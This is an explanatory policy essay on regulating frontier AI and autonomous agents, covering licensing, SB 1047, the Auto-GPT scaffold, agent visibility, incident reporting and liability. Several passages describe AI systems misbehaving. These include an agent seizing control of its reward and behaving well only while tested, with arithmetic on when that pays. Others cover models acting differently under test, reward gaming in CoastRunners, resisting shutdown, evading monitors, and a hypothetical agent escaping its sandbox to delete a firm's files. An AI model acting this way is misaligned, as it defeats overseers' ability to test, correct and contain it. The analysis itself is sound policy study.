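At a hearing that summer, Blumenthal put licences for "high risk AI development" first among the rules that he thought were gaining support in both parties, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript: Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation*. In September he and the Republican Josh Hawley published a framework for a law. The Center for AI Safety's *The Landscape of US AI Legislation* summarises it. (The Center is the nonprofit behind the statement on extinction risk of May 2023.)

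- An independent body would license general-purpose AI systems and AI in high-risk situations, under strong rules against conflicts of interest.
- Companies would disclose details of their training data and label AI output.
- People would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, and to have a human review its decisions.
- Courts could hold AI companies liable for harm.
- Export controls and sanctions would keep frontier systems from hostile governments and criminals.

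Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed the framework at a hearing. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog told the senators that transparency, ethical principles and work against bias were "vital but only half measures", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript: US Senate Judiciary Hearing on Oversight of A.I.*

The framework was an outline that did not specify how large a general-purpose system had to be before it needed a licence, or whether developers needed one to train the system or only to sell it. The Center for AI Safety noted that the details still had to be worked out and that none of the AI bills it discussed had come to a vote. Two further bills would have created agencies for digital platforms, and one of these bills included a yearly federal licence, but neither required developers to test new models before releasing them.

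Voters seemed to support requiring advance approval for certain AI systems. Anderljung and colleagues cite a poll from January 2022 in which 52 percent were in favor, and one from April 2023 in which 70 percent were. But public support did not guarantee a law. In 2022, two popular bills to regulate the technology industry never got a vote after the industry spent $37 million lobbying against them.

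### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that others could verify, and to use the time to agree on safety protocols. If they did not stop quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

Hendrix records that in the May hearing, Hawley described the letter's proposal as a halt to any further AI development. Marcus, who had signed the letter along with about 27,000 others, corrected him. The letter covered only systems such as a future GPT-5 and called for more research on making AI trustworthy. Marcus said that he had signed to support its spirit rather than its exact terms, and that he really wanted a moratorium on wide release until developers had good safety cases.

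Altman thought the letter had "the frame" wrong. He asked what developers would do after a six-month pause, and whether they would stop for another six. Instead of a fixed pause, he preferred audits and safety standards that a model must pass before training. He also told the senators that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. If so, the pause would have had little effect on OpenAI and mostly held back rivals trying to overtake GPT-4.

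His objection was fair, since a deadline does not set the conditions that should be met by then. But the standards he preferred did not exist yet, and the letter asked for time to write them. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical.

A moratorium also has to define which systems it covers. "More powerful than GPT-4" could mean more compute, better test scores or more dangerous abilities, and the letter did not specify which. A limit on compute would have let a company improve a smaller model without restriction. If the limit were based on test scores, nobody would have known that a training run broke the rule until after it had happened.

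### Objections to licensing

Many people who favoured regulation disliked licences. Hawley told the witnesses that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", though he backed a licensing plan himself soon afterwards. Marcus feared that rules would look like action but mainly keep out small competitors, because only the big companies could afford to follow them. These concerns were stronger because the best-known advocate of licences ran the leading company.

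Altman replied that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and not on start-ups and independent researchers. Anderljung and colleagues proposed waiting periods before former regulators can work for the companies they oversaw, regular reviews by independent experts, and involving a wide range of interest groups in making the rules. They conceded that licences could still concentrate power in the companies that hold them, and that corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse licensing.

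With a high compute threshold, the worry that licensing would burden small competitors seems exaggerated, because a company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 FLOP can also afford the paperwork. Regulatory capture is the more serious problem. The regulator would need people who understand frontier models, and nearly all of them worked for the companies it would regulate.

The data scientist Jeremy Howard objected on behalf of open models. He was one of two outside speakers at GovAI's *Webinar: How Should Frontier AI Models be Regulated?* (2023), which discussed the plan in *Frontier AI Regulation*. In his essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard argues that a foundation model is a general-purpose tool, so no developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A developer required to guarantee this could only withhold the model. The companies and governments with full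 access would then have great power over everyone else, and outsiders would find it harder to study the models or build defences. He would regulate harmful applications instead of development.

Anderljung and colleagues agreed that open models are valuable because they are cheap to use and academics can examine them. They compared delaying publication of the most dangerous ones to the way security researchers keep a software flaw quiet until the maker has fixed it. A delay makes sense for a flaw that someone can fix, but a model that can design pathogens may stay dangerous for as long as people can run it, so the delay could be permanent.

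Their proposal might also have covered some models below the threshold. Someone could download an open model just under the threshold and train it further until it passed. To prevent this, they suggested minimal requirements for open models trained with 10 to 100 times less compute. With a threshold of 10^26, these requirements would start at 10^24, where a training run costs about $1.4 million. Many start-ups and some universities can afford that, and these are the developers Altman wanted to leave alone.

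Another objection was that Congress would be acting too soon. *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, published by Understanding AI in the week of Altman's testimony, argued that his proposal to license foundation models "isn't ready for prime time". Anderljung and colleagues, who were among the proponents of licensing, partly agreed. They also feared rigid rules, and added that regulators might expand the list of dangerous abilities over time.

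Better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute, so a fixed compute threshold gradually misses dangerous models. The paper suggests lowering the threshold by a formula. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall to 1.25 × 10^25 after three years, less than it took to train GPT-4. If chip prices stayed the same, the cost of a training run at the threshold would fall from $140 million to under $18 million, and a law written for a few very large companies would come to cover far more without being amended.

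The sensible order was the one in which the paper lists its building blocks, with standards and visibility first and licences only if the risks grew. Waiting has drawbacks too, because setting up an agency takes years and the government may not learn that it needs licences until after an accident they were meant to prevent.

Companies could also move abroad. Altman warned the senators that slowing American industry might let China or someone else get ahead. Anderljung and colleagues replied that a country can apply its rules to any model its residents use, wherever the developer is based. Companies want those customers, which is why many follow Californian and European rules elsewhere.

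That reply works for a release licence but is much weaker for a development licence, which was supposed to cover models with no customers. A company could train its model in a country that does not require a licence, use it there, and export only the software or drugs that the model helped to design. Controlling chips would give a government more leverage, since a developer needs thousands of them wherever it trains a model.

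### California's SB 1047 and the bills in Congress

California came closest to a binding rule on development. In September 2023, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill that did little more than state an intention to regulate AI, and in 2024 he followed it with Senate Bill 1047. The first version of that bill would have created a state office to oversee developers, but legislators removed the office before passing the bill.

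SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. These requirements resemble the conditions that Anderljung and colleagues had proposed for a development licence, but the bill would not have required a licence, and no official would have checked compliance in advance. The attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the rules.

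The bill also dealt with internal use more directly than any of the federal proposals of 2023. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, its developer could have used it only for training, evaluation and legal compliance. For example, if an agent's hacking ability posed such a risk, the company could have kept studying the agent but would have had to stop using it to write code. A similar rule bars experimental aircraft from carrying paid cargo.

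Governor Newsom vetoed the bill because it left out smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. But a law that covered those would have burdened start-ups and open developers, whom other critics of the bill wanted to protect. The state's later law, SB 53, kept the written safety plans and dropped the ban on dangerous use. New York's legislators also dropped their ban on releasing certain models.

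Senators Hawley and Blumenthal made a further proposal in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require the Department of Energy to test models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers who did not take part would be barred from releasing their models, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. They could still train a model and use it internally without the department's consent. The FRONTIER Act resembles the White House accord of 2026 and is closer to supervision than to licensing. Both bills were still pending in late 2026 and will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

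### Calls to slow automated AI research

By 2026 the demand for a slowdown was coming from inside the companies. The 2023 letter was about the size of the next model, but staff were now concerned that AI systems were beginning to do the research that produces their successors, which might make progress too fast for anyone to check. They made this case in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed itself to the first without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

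Evaluators inside a company could see how it used its own AI systems, but none of the 2023 licensing plans arranged for this in any detail. Evaluators could also only report what they saw unless someone gave them the power to halt the work. The coordinated slowdown still depended on companies that were competing with each other.

A slowdown in automated research is also harder to define than a limit on training runs, which can at least be stated as a number. Automated research consists of ordinary activities, such as writing code, choosing experiments and reading the results, and engineers had been handing parts of them to AI systems for years. A rule could limit the share of research that AI does, but the company would have to measure that share itself and could dispute how each task is counted. It could limit the computing power that agents use, but the same chips also serve customers.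 A rule would naturally exempt safety research, which the signatories of 2023 had also wanted more of, but a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better researcher.

A narrower rule would be easier to check. It could require a named person's approval before an agent starts a large training run or changes the code that trains its successor. The company's logs would show whether someone had given that approval. Such a rule would restrict what the agent may do by itself without limiting the pace of research.

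## Proposals for rules on autonomy itself

A rule that requires a person's approval before an agent takes a certain step regulates the agent's autonomy, whatever the size of its model. Lawmakers in 2023 used autonomy to define AI but imposed almost no duties based on how autonomous a system was.

### Autonomy in the definitions of 2023

The European Parliament's text of June 2023 defined an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A recital defined autonomy as at least some independence from human control and some ability to operate without human intervention. This definition covers both a spam filter and an agent that runs a company's servers.

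A developer's obligations depended mostly on whether the system was a foundation model or would be used for a purpose on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring or credit scoring, rather than on how autonomous it was. Parliament came closest to regulating autonomy in its rules on human oversight. Developers of high-risk systems had to take the level of automation into account when they designed that oversight, and everyone the Act covered was to make "best efforts" to keep AI under appropriate human control. Parliament did not set a limit on how autonomous a system could be.

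The UK white paper defined AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy. Ministers singled out autonomy because some systems can make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control, which makes it hard to assign responsibility for the outcome. This described the problem with agents well, but the white paper created no duties.

### Auto-GPT

Toran Bruce Richards, a video game developer, published Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He had not trained a model. His program was a scaffold that anyone with access to OpenAI's programming interface could download and run. The user typed in a role and a few goals, and the program repeated this loop:

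1. It sent GPT-4 the goals, a record of earlier steps and a list of available commands.
2. GPT-4 replied with its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and a command.
3. The program carried out the command, which might be to search the web, write a file, run code or start another copy of the model on part of the task.
4. It added the result to the record and began again.

Imitators followed within days. The first version of BabyAGI was only about 140 lines of code, and AgentGPT ran in a web browser. An anonymous user set up a version called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It looked up the most powerful nuclear weapons and posted about its plans on Twitter, but got no further.

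None of these programs worked well. Users found that Auto-GPT repeated steps it had already taken, lost track of its goals or got stuck in loops. Auto-GPT was also expensive. At OpenAI's prices that spring, a step that sent 7,000 tokens to GPT-4 and got 1,000 back cost 27 cents, so a task of 50 steps cost $13.50, even if it failed. Small errors at each step add up over a long task, and in ARC's tests, agents built on GPT-4 completed only the easiest tasks.

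Auto-GPT did little harm, but it showed that people outside AI labs could turn a released model into an agent in an afternoon. Nobody in the EU, the UK or the US had an AI-specific duty to check such an agent. Laws on hacking and fraud applied to the user, as they would have without AI.

Parliament's text would have changed this only in part. OpenAI would have had to assess GPT-4's foreseeable risks before release. Richards would mostly have been exempt, because the text excluded free and open-source components other than foundation models unless someone built them into certain regulated systems. It also excluded people using AI for private purposes. A business that used Auto-GPT to screen job applicants would have had duties, because hiring was on the high-risk list. Most of the responsibility would therefore have stayed with OpenAI. The company could hardly have called such agents unforeseeable,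 because ARC had put GPT-4 in a similar scaffold before the model's release.

### Four features of an agent

In February 2023, a few weeks before Auto-GPT appeared, a group of 22 researchers tried to describe what makes one AI system more of an agent than another. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They list four features that increase it, especially in combination:

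- Underspecification: the system can reach a goal although nobody has spelled out how.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to choose the search terms, read the papers and write the summary. A more agentic system would take only the topic and do the rest, and the user might not be able to choose which papers it included.

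They distinguish agency from autonomy, which they connect mainly with directness of impact. A factory robot that can work for a long time without an operator is highly autonomous, but it has no agency in their sense because it follows a fixed procedure and affects only the product it is making.

Some critics object to calling software an agent because the term might excuse the people who built it. Chan and colleagues reply that a principal can be responsible for an agent, just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring. They chose the word because they think developers do not fully control how these systems behave.

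They expect some harms to build up slowly. Each decision might look trivial, but the total harm could be serious and hard to reverse. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. They also worry about recommendation systems that companies train to maximise long-term engagement, because such a system can score better by changing what its users want.

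Another harm is a gradual loss of control. Companies and governments may hand over one task after another to AI systems because their competitors do, until nobody can explain the overall plan a system is following. Power could also concentrate in the few companies that own the systems.

The last group of harms comes from unexpected behaviour. In the video game CoastRunners, an AI system drove in circles instead of finishing the race because that earned more points. A system might also seek money or influence because they help with almost any goal. The evidence for this was limited in early 2023. One experiment had found that more reinforcement learning made a language model express such aims more often, but the paper notes that expressing an aim is different from pursuing it.

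The paper observes that neither the EU's draft law nor the UK's plans covered the development of agentic systems. It suggests that society could agree on a threshold of agency and ban systems above it from sectors such as energy, finance, health care, criminal justice and the military. Such a ban would have protected the public from a badly understood agent in a hospital, but it would not have stopped an AI company from using its own unreleased agent to write code, since software development is not on the list.

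### Could a regulator measure agency?

Chan and colleagues proposed the threshold in a few sentences and left the measurements to future research. A regulator would need a way to measure each feature, and the obvious methods all have weaknesses.

| Feature | Possible measure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | How much of the procedure the user leaves out | A short instruction may start a fixed routine |
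| Directness of impact | Number of actions for each human approval | A person may approve everything without reading it, and one action may run a long program |
| Goal-directedness | How often the system finds another route after an obstacle | The result depends on which obstacles the testers choose |
| Long-term planning | Length of the tasks it completes, as in METR's time horizons | The time a task takes a person does not show how far ahead the system plans |

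The second measure is the most practical. An inspector can count actions and approvals in a log, and an agent that takes 200 actions between approvals is clearly less supervised than one that takes two. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system partly as one that people check much less often than it acts. But the same review lists "approval fatigue" among the problems of keeping a person in the loop, so supervision may be poor even when approvals are frequent.

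The regulator would also have to combine the four scores. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1, and a factory robot scores 0, 1, 1 and 0 while an office agent scores 0.5 on all four. Averaging gives both 0.5, while multiplying gives the robot 0 and the office agent about 0.06. Multiplication agrees better with Chan and colleagues' view that the robot has no agency. But it would also give 0 to any agent that needs approval for every action, even if its user clicks "yes" each time without looking.

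It is also unclear what the regulator should measure. By default, Auto-GPT required the user's approval before each command, but the user could remove this requirement by switching on "continuous mode". Doing so raised the directness of impact from almost nothing to its maximum without changing the model or the scaffold. A score for GPT-4 would not have captured this difference, and a score for Auto-GPT would have changed whenever a user changed the setting.

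Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that a system becomes an agent when a developer puts it in a loop with tools, and they reject the idea of a scale altogether. On their account, a small, old model has a lot of agency if it runs in a loop and can change a company's database, while the most advanced language model has none if it only writes text. This gives lawmakers a clear test that does not depend on the size of the model, but the test is too broad to decide by itself which agents need strict rules. A script that sorts one person's email could pass it, and two agents with the same loop can differ greatly in what their owners let them do.

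A law could instead list actions that an agent may take only with a person's approval, such as spending more than a certain amount, changing software that other people rely on, or creating further agents. An inspector could check the agent's settings and logs without anyone having to calculate a score for agency. The list would miss harmful actions that nobody had thought to include, and the approval would have to come from someone with the time and knowledge to refuse. But it would work for internal agents as well as public ones.

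### A ban on agents that nobody can test

Five researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists in AI, proposed a much stricter rule in the journal *Science* in April 2024. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that governments should not let anyone build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". These are systems that choose between plans according to how well each serves a goal over a long period. The argument concerns mainly agents that developers train with reinforcement learning:

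1. The developer trains the agent to get as much reward as possible over a long time.
2. People control the reward and can withhold it, for example by shutting the agent down.
3. A sufficiently capable agent could therefore secure more reward by taking that control away from them than by doing what they want.
4. A test that gives the agent a real chance to do this is dangerous. A test that gives it no real chance is uninformative, because a capable agent can recognise the situation and behave well until a better opportunity comes.
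5. If nobody can test such an agent both safely and informatively, nobody should build it.

Some arithmetic shows why the long period matters. Suppose the agent earns a reward of w per day for honest work, and the most it could ever get is 1 per day. It could instead spend k days preparing to seize control of the reward, earning nothing meanwhile. With probability p it succeeds and gets the full reward from then on, and otherwise it gets nothing. If it looks T days ahead, seizing control pays when:

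p(T − k) > wT

If w is 0.8 and k is 30, an agent that looks ahead 150 days or less has no reason to try, even if it is certain to succeed. An agent that looks one year ahead should try if its chance of success is above 87 percent. For one that looks ten years ahead, the threshold falls to 81 percent, because preparation takes up a smaller share of a longer horizon.

An old example of the fourth step comes from the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. He wanted to remove mutants that copied themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stopped copying themselves until it was over. They had no plans, so an agent may not need to be sophisticated to pass a safety test for the wrong reason. Apollo Research later found evidence that language models also behave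 differently when they recognise a test.

The argument is less certain at the second and third steps. Rewards shape a model during training, but the finished model may pursue something else, such as completing the task or pleasing the user. It would then have less reason to seize control of the reward, but it still might not be safe, because it might resist a shutdown that prevented it from finishing. The conclusion therefore depends on what training produces, which researchers can study in weaker agents with little danger.

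Others might object that the fourth step proves less than it seems to. A failed test is still useful because it shows that a developer should stop. Researchers can also examine a model's inner workings instead of relying on its behaviour. These methods could catch many dangerous agents, but neither can yet show that a highly capable agent is safe. Cohen and colleagues think a developer would need that assurance.

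The ban would also be hard to define. A developer could claim that its agent plans only until the end of each task, however long the task. A threshold based on capability would be circular, as it was for development licences. To address this, Cohen and colleagues propose strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents, which brings back the problems of measuring compute.

Companies would also lose money by complying. Chan and colleagues predicted in 2023 that competition would push companies and armies towards more agentic systems, because these need less human work and can find solutions that people would miss. A country that banned them on its own would give up those benefits and might still face agents built elsewhere. None of the laws described so far contains such a ban.

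### Making agents visible

A milder approach lets companies build agents but makes it easier for others to see what the agents are doing. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, describe three measures:

- An identifier tells a website, a bank or another person that they are dealing with an AI agent, and possibly which one. It can link to an "agent card" that lists the agent's developer, its user, its tools and what it may do.
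- Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions as it takes them. The software could pause an agent that tries to spend too much money or uses a tool outside its permissions.
- Activity logs record what the agent received and did, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident later.

Monitoring can stop an agent before it does harm, but only if the software can detect the problem immediately. Logs are better for harm that builds up slowly, such as a hiring agent's bias, which may show only after hundreds of decisions. Investigators might also have to combine the logs of several agents, because one agent can start others or continue another's work.

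Every request to GPT-4 went through OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI, the "deployer" in the paper's terms, could have applied all three measures to much of what people did with Auto-GPT. But it would not have seen everything the program did on the user's own computer.

The measures are also weaker against people who want to avoid them. Someone can run an open model on their own hardware, where no deployer is monitoring it, or combine models from several companies so that each company sees only part of the project. Companies that rent out computing power could help oversee very large operations, because running thousands of agents takes a lot of chips.

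The main drawback is the risk to privacy. An agent that handles someone's email, bank account and medical appointments produces logs that describe that person's life. Some business customers already pay for services that keep no records of their requests. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting more information only where the risk is higher, and giving investigators the least detail they need. They present the three measures as options for further study and do not recommend that governments require them now.

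The paper's definition of deployment includes internal use, so it would cover an agent that a company uses but has not released. The company would then be the developer, deployer and user at once, and its logs would be useful to outsiders only if someone outside the company had a right to see them. An agent that can break into networks might also be able to alter its own logs, so they should be stored where it cannot reach them.

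### Do current laws mention agents?

Several papers from 2026 claim that the law has not caught up with any of this. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*. They write that there are no references to "agent", "agentic" or autonomous AI systems in the companies' frontier safety policies, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards body NIST, the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001, or the EU's AI Act.

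That is wrong about autonomy in at least three of the four. The AI Act kept Parliament's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" in its definition of an AI system. NIST's framework uses the same phrase, and Osmond and Jego quote its statement that arrangements between people and AI "can span from fully autonomous to fully manual". Anthropic's 2023 policy included early signs of autonomy in its threshold for the third safety level.

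The AI Act also does more with the idea than the Parliament's draft did:

- Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems to match their risks, their level of autonomy and the context in which people use them.
- Article 7 tells the Commission to consider how autonomously a system acts when it adds uses to the high-risk list.
- Annex XIII includes a model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access among the criteria for deciding whether it poses systemic risk.
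- Recital 110 mentions the risks of tool use and of models that copy themselves.

So the Act does attach some consequences to autonomy, though it sets no limit on it and does not define an AI agent. Zhang and colleagues' claim is better supported when they write that these frameworks do little to directly address agents that act on other systems, keep memories and delegate work to one another. Osmond and Jego found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI anywhere.

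A law can apply to agents without mentioning them. The Dutch tax authority used an automated system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), the tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence because an organisation that chooses to use such a system is responsible for what the system does.

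### How the AI Act applies to an agent

An agent is an AI system under the Act, and the model inside it may also be subject to the rules for general-purpose models. Whether the strictest rules for systems apply depends on the agent's intended purpose. Once the high-risk rules take effect, an employer who uses an agent to screen job applicants will have to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs and suspend its use if it appears to present a risk. An employer who uses the same agent only to write software will have none of these duties, because software development is not on the high-risk list.

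Osmond and Jego think the idea of an intended purpose does not suit agents, because nobody can predict each step an agent will take. They are right that a developer may not know what people will use a general-purpose agent for. But a regulator can require an agent to stay within certain permissions without predicting each step.

They also argue that the Act's division between providers and deployers stops working when a company takes someone else's open model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The legal text is clearer than they suggest. A company that builds a system and puts it into service under its own name is that system's provider, even if another company trained the model. Under Article 25, a business that changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. Deciding who caused a particular failure is harder, because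 the fault may lie in the model, the scaffold or the way they interact.

### Singapore and NIST

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the first governance framework written for agents. The voluntary framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions before they use it, make named people accountable for it, and decide which actions need human approval. It also advises them to test and monitor the agent and tell its users what it can do. This is close to regulating autonomy through permissions, and it does not require a single autonomy score.

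Zhang and colleagues note that Singapore published the framework 14 months after Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had launched agents that could operate a computer, a browser or a code repository, and no binding standard for agents applied to any of them at launch.

In February 2026, NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Its subjects include agent security and identity, the problem that identifiers are meant to solve. NIST's standards are voluntary, so the initiative cannot forbid anything by itself. Its results could still be important, because companies need a common format for their agents to identify themselves to each other's websites, and legislators can later require a standard that already works.

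### Reed's proposals for agents at work

Reed and colleagues, writing in July 2026, looked at banks, online platforms and other regulated businesses that use agents. Microsoft funded their research, which matters because they discuss how to share responsibility between AI suppliers and their customers. They recommend three changes.

Some proposals would extend regulation to the companies that supply AI agents to banks. A bank may have to control the risks of an agent whose weaknesses only the developer knows, and the developer may not know how the bank will use it. Regulators could require banks to get certain promises from their suppliers, or supervise the most important suppliers directly.

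Reed and colleagues would also judge an agent by whether it performs at least as well as a person would in the same situation. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly compares self-driving vehicles with careful and competent human drivers. The standard is easy to understand, and courts already know how to ask other professionals what a competent person would have done. It works less well for the risks that agents add. A bad decision by one bank clerk affects a limited number of customers, whereas thousands of agents built on the same model may all make it at once. Reed and colleagues recognise this danger of correlated behaviour.

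Finally, they want reviewers to oversee the agent while it is working, with real-time access to its logs and test results and perhaps the authority to suspend it. Other AI systems would probably have to do most of the monitoring, because people are too slow. This resembles the monitoring that Chan and colleagues described in 2024, but with a regulator involved. Reed and colleagues point out that agents may learn during training to get around monitoring that stands between them and their goal.

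Monitoring creates the same bad incentive as testing, since a company that looks carefully produces evidence that others can use against it. Regulators would therefore have to punish poor monitoring itself, or give companies some credit for reporting what they find.

None of these proposals was written for an AI company that uses its own agent to develop the next model, but some would be easier to apply there. Reed and colleagues worry that the developer, the business that adapts the agent and the final user each know only part of the risk. In the AI company, all three are the same organisation. It trained the model, built the scaffold, chose the permissions and holds the logs, so it does not depend on a supplier for information about the risk. However, no regulator has the right to inspect the logs.

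## Reporting and liability when a system under development causes harm

In mid-2023, a developer whose unreleased agent damaged someone else's computers had no AI-specific duty to tell the victim or the government. Even a regulator with the right to inspect a company's logs would need a reason to do so, usually an accident. The victim could sue under general law if it could work out whose agent had caused the damage.

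### The law in mid-2023

Suppose that in July 2023 an AI company gives its unreleased agent a series of hacking exercises. The agent gets onto the internet, breaks into the servers of a small software firm and deletes files belonging to the firm's customers. The next morning an engineer at the AI company reads the log.

If an employee discovers that an AI agent her company is developing has caused a data breach at another organisation, she could keep it within the company. Data breach laws mostly put the duty to report on the organisation that held the data, which in this case is the victim. Under EU data protection law, for example, that organisation normally has 72 hours to notify the authorities once it learns that personal data is affected. But it can report only what it has noticed, and it may not know that an AI agent was involved.

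The European Parliament's draft of the AI Act required companies to report serious incidents, also within 72 hours, but only for high-risk systems they had placed on the EU market. Hacking exercises were not on the high-risk list, and the company had not placed the agent on any market.

Most public knowledge of AI accidents came from the press. Volunteers and editors compile the AI Incident Database, the best-known register, largely from news reports. This works for a self-driving car that hits someone, because people see it happen. An accident inside a laboratory would reach the database only if the company or the victim disclosed it. The FTC could question companies, and in 2023 it sent OpenAI a 20-page letter about its security practices and handling of personal data, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. But the FTC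 would have to suspect an accident before it could ask about one.

Criminal law was a poor fit because the relevant offences depended on what a person intended or knew. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires them to know that the access is unauthorised. If an agent broke into a computer when the engineer running it only meant it to solve some exercises, she would be hard to prosecute under either law. A prosecutor would have a better case if the engineer had watched the agent break in and let it continue.

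Under product liability, an injured person normally does not have to prove that anyone was careless. However, American courts apply it to those who sell or supply a defective product, and the EU's 1985 directive let a manufacturer escape liability by proving that it had never put the product into circulation. Nobody had supplied this agent to anyone, so the software firm would have had to rely mainly on negligence.

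### A negligence claim against the developer

To win, the firm would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed in that duty, and thereby caused damage that the law compensates. For the second step, American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company is careless if it skips a precaution for which:

B < P × L

- B is the cost of the precaution.
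- P is the probability of the accident without it.
- L is the loss if the accident happens.

Suppose a stronger sandbox would have cost $200,000 and prevented the break-in, and such a break-in does $20 million of damage. The company should have paid for the sandbox if the chance of a break-in was above 1 percent. Skipping it looks sensible if the company expected a slightly better chatbot and put the chance at one in 10,000, for an expected loss of $2,000, but careless if the chance was 5 percent, for an expected loss of $1 million.

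Courts use the probability that a reasonable developer would have estimated at the time. They are not supposed to judge with hindsight, but they don't excuse a company for failing to investigate. The developer's experts would testify that nobody could reliably predict a model's abilities before training, which was true in 2023. The firm's best reply would be to identify a cheaper precaution. If a day of testing in a simple scaffold would have cost $20,000 and exposed the danger in time, the formula required it at any probability above 0.1 percent. The firm would then be arguing that the developer should have tested for the danger, which is much easier to show than that it should have known about it.

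Foreseeability also limits which harms the developer must pay for. In general, the kind of harm must have been foreseeable, but not the exact way it came about, so a lot depends on how the lawyers describe the kind of harm. Damage by an agent with internet access was foreseeable in July 2023, since OpenAI's GPT-4 System Card had already described ARC's tests for a similar danger. It was harder to foresee that an agent would find an unknown software flaw and use it against a stranger. In its defense, the developer could cite ARC's reassuring results for GPT-4.

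The developer could also argue that it had contained its agent as well as anyone else in the industry did. American courts treat that as evidence of reasonable care but not as a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held a tug company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though most tugs had none. Radios were cheap and known to work, whereas in 2023 there was no accepted standard for containing an agent, so a court would have had to decide how strong a sandbox should be.

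Proof would probably have been the firm's biggest problem. The records of what the agent did, and of what the developer knew about it, would all have been on the developer's servers. An American claimant can usually demand such records only after suing, and to sue it needs to know who attacked it. The developer might also have blamed the firm for leaving a flaw unpatched, which in most states would reduce the damages. If the agent had only read files or taken a service offline for a day, the loss might have been purely financial, which negligence law often doesn't compensate.

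### Proposals of 2023 and 2024

In a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, most experts agreed that AI labs should report accidents and near misses to government bodies and to one another. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would have made an incident-reporting programme a condition of a licence. The most specific proposal was in California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Incidents included a model acting on its own or a critical failure of its controls, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt.

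Collecting reports of near misses helps aviation regulators learn of dangers before anyone crashes. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential scheme through which pilots report their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Pilots therefore lose little by reporting, whereas an AI company could lose a great deal because its report might be the first evidence in a lawsuit.

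Other proposals would have made it easier to win that lawsuit. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat training and deploying advanced models as an abnormally dangerous activity, as they do blasting with explosives. Under this rule, known as strict liability, a company that blasts must pay for the damage however careful it was.

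Under that rule, the software firm would still have to prove whose agent broke in, but not what a good sandbox looks like. Foreseeability would still matter, because courts ask whether an activity carries a foreseeable and serious risk before they call it abnormally dangerous. But they would ask this about frontier AI in general, not about one model's surprising ability, so the claim would be much easier to prove.

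A common objection to strict liability is that developers might develop too little, because they would pay for all the harm their models do but receive only part of the benefit. This worry is reasonable for a released model that helps millions of people, but weaker for an agent that, during testing, breaks into the computers of a firm that never used it.

A company also can't pay more than it has. If it is worth $100 billion, an accident that causes $1 trillion in damage will cost its shareholders no more than one that causes $100 billion. Weil therefore wanted developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer would examine their precautions and charge them for the risk in advance. American nuclear operators already have to carry insurance, but Congress capped their total liability because private insurers would not cover the worst accidents. The worst AI accidents might leave nobody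 to pay damages or bring a lawsuit.

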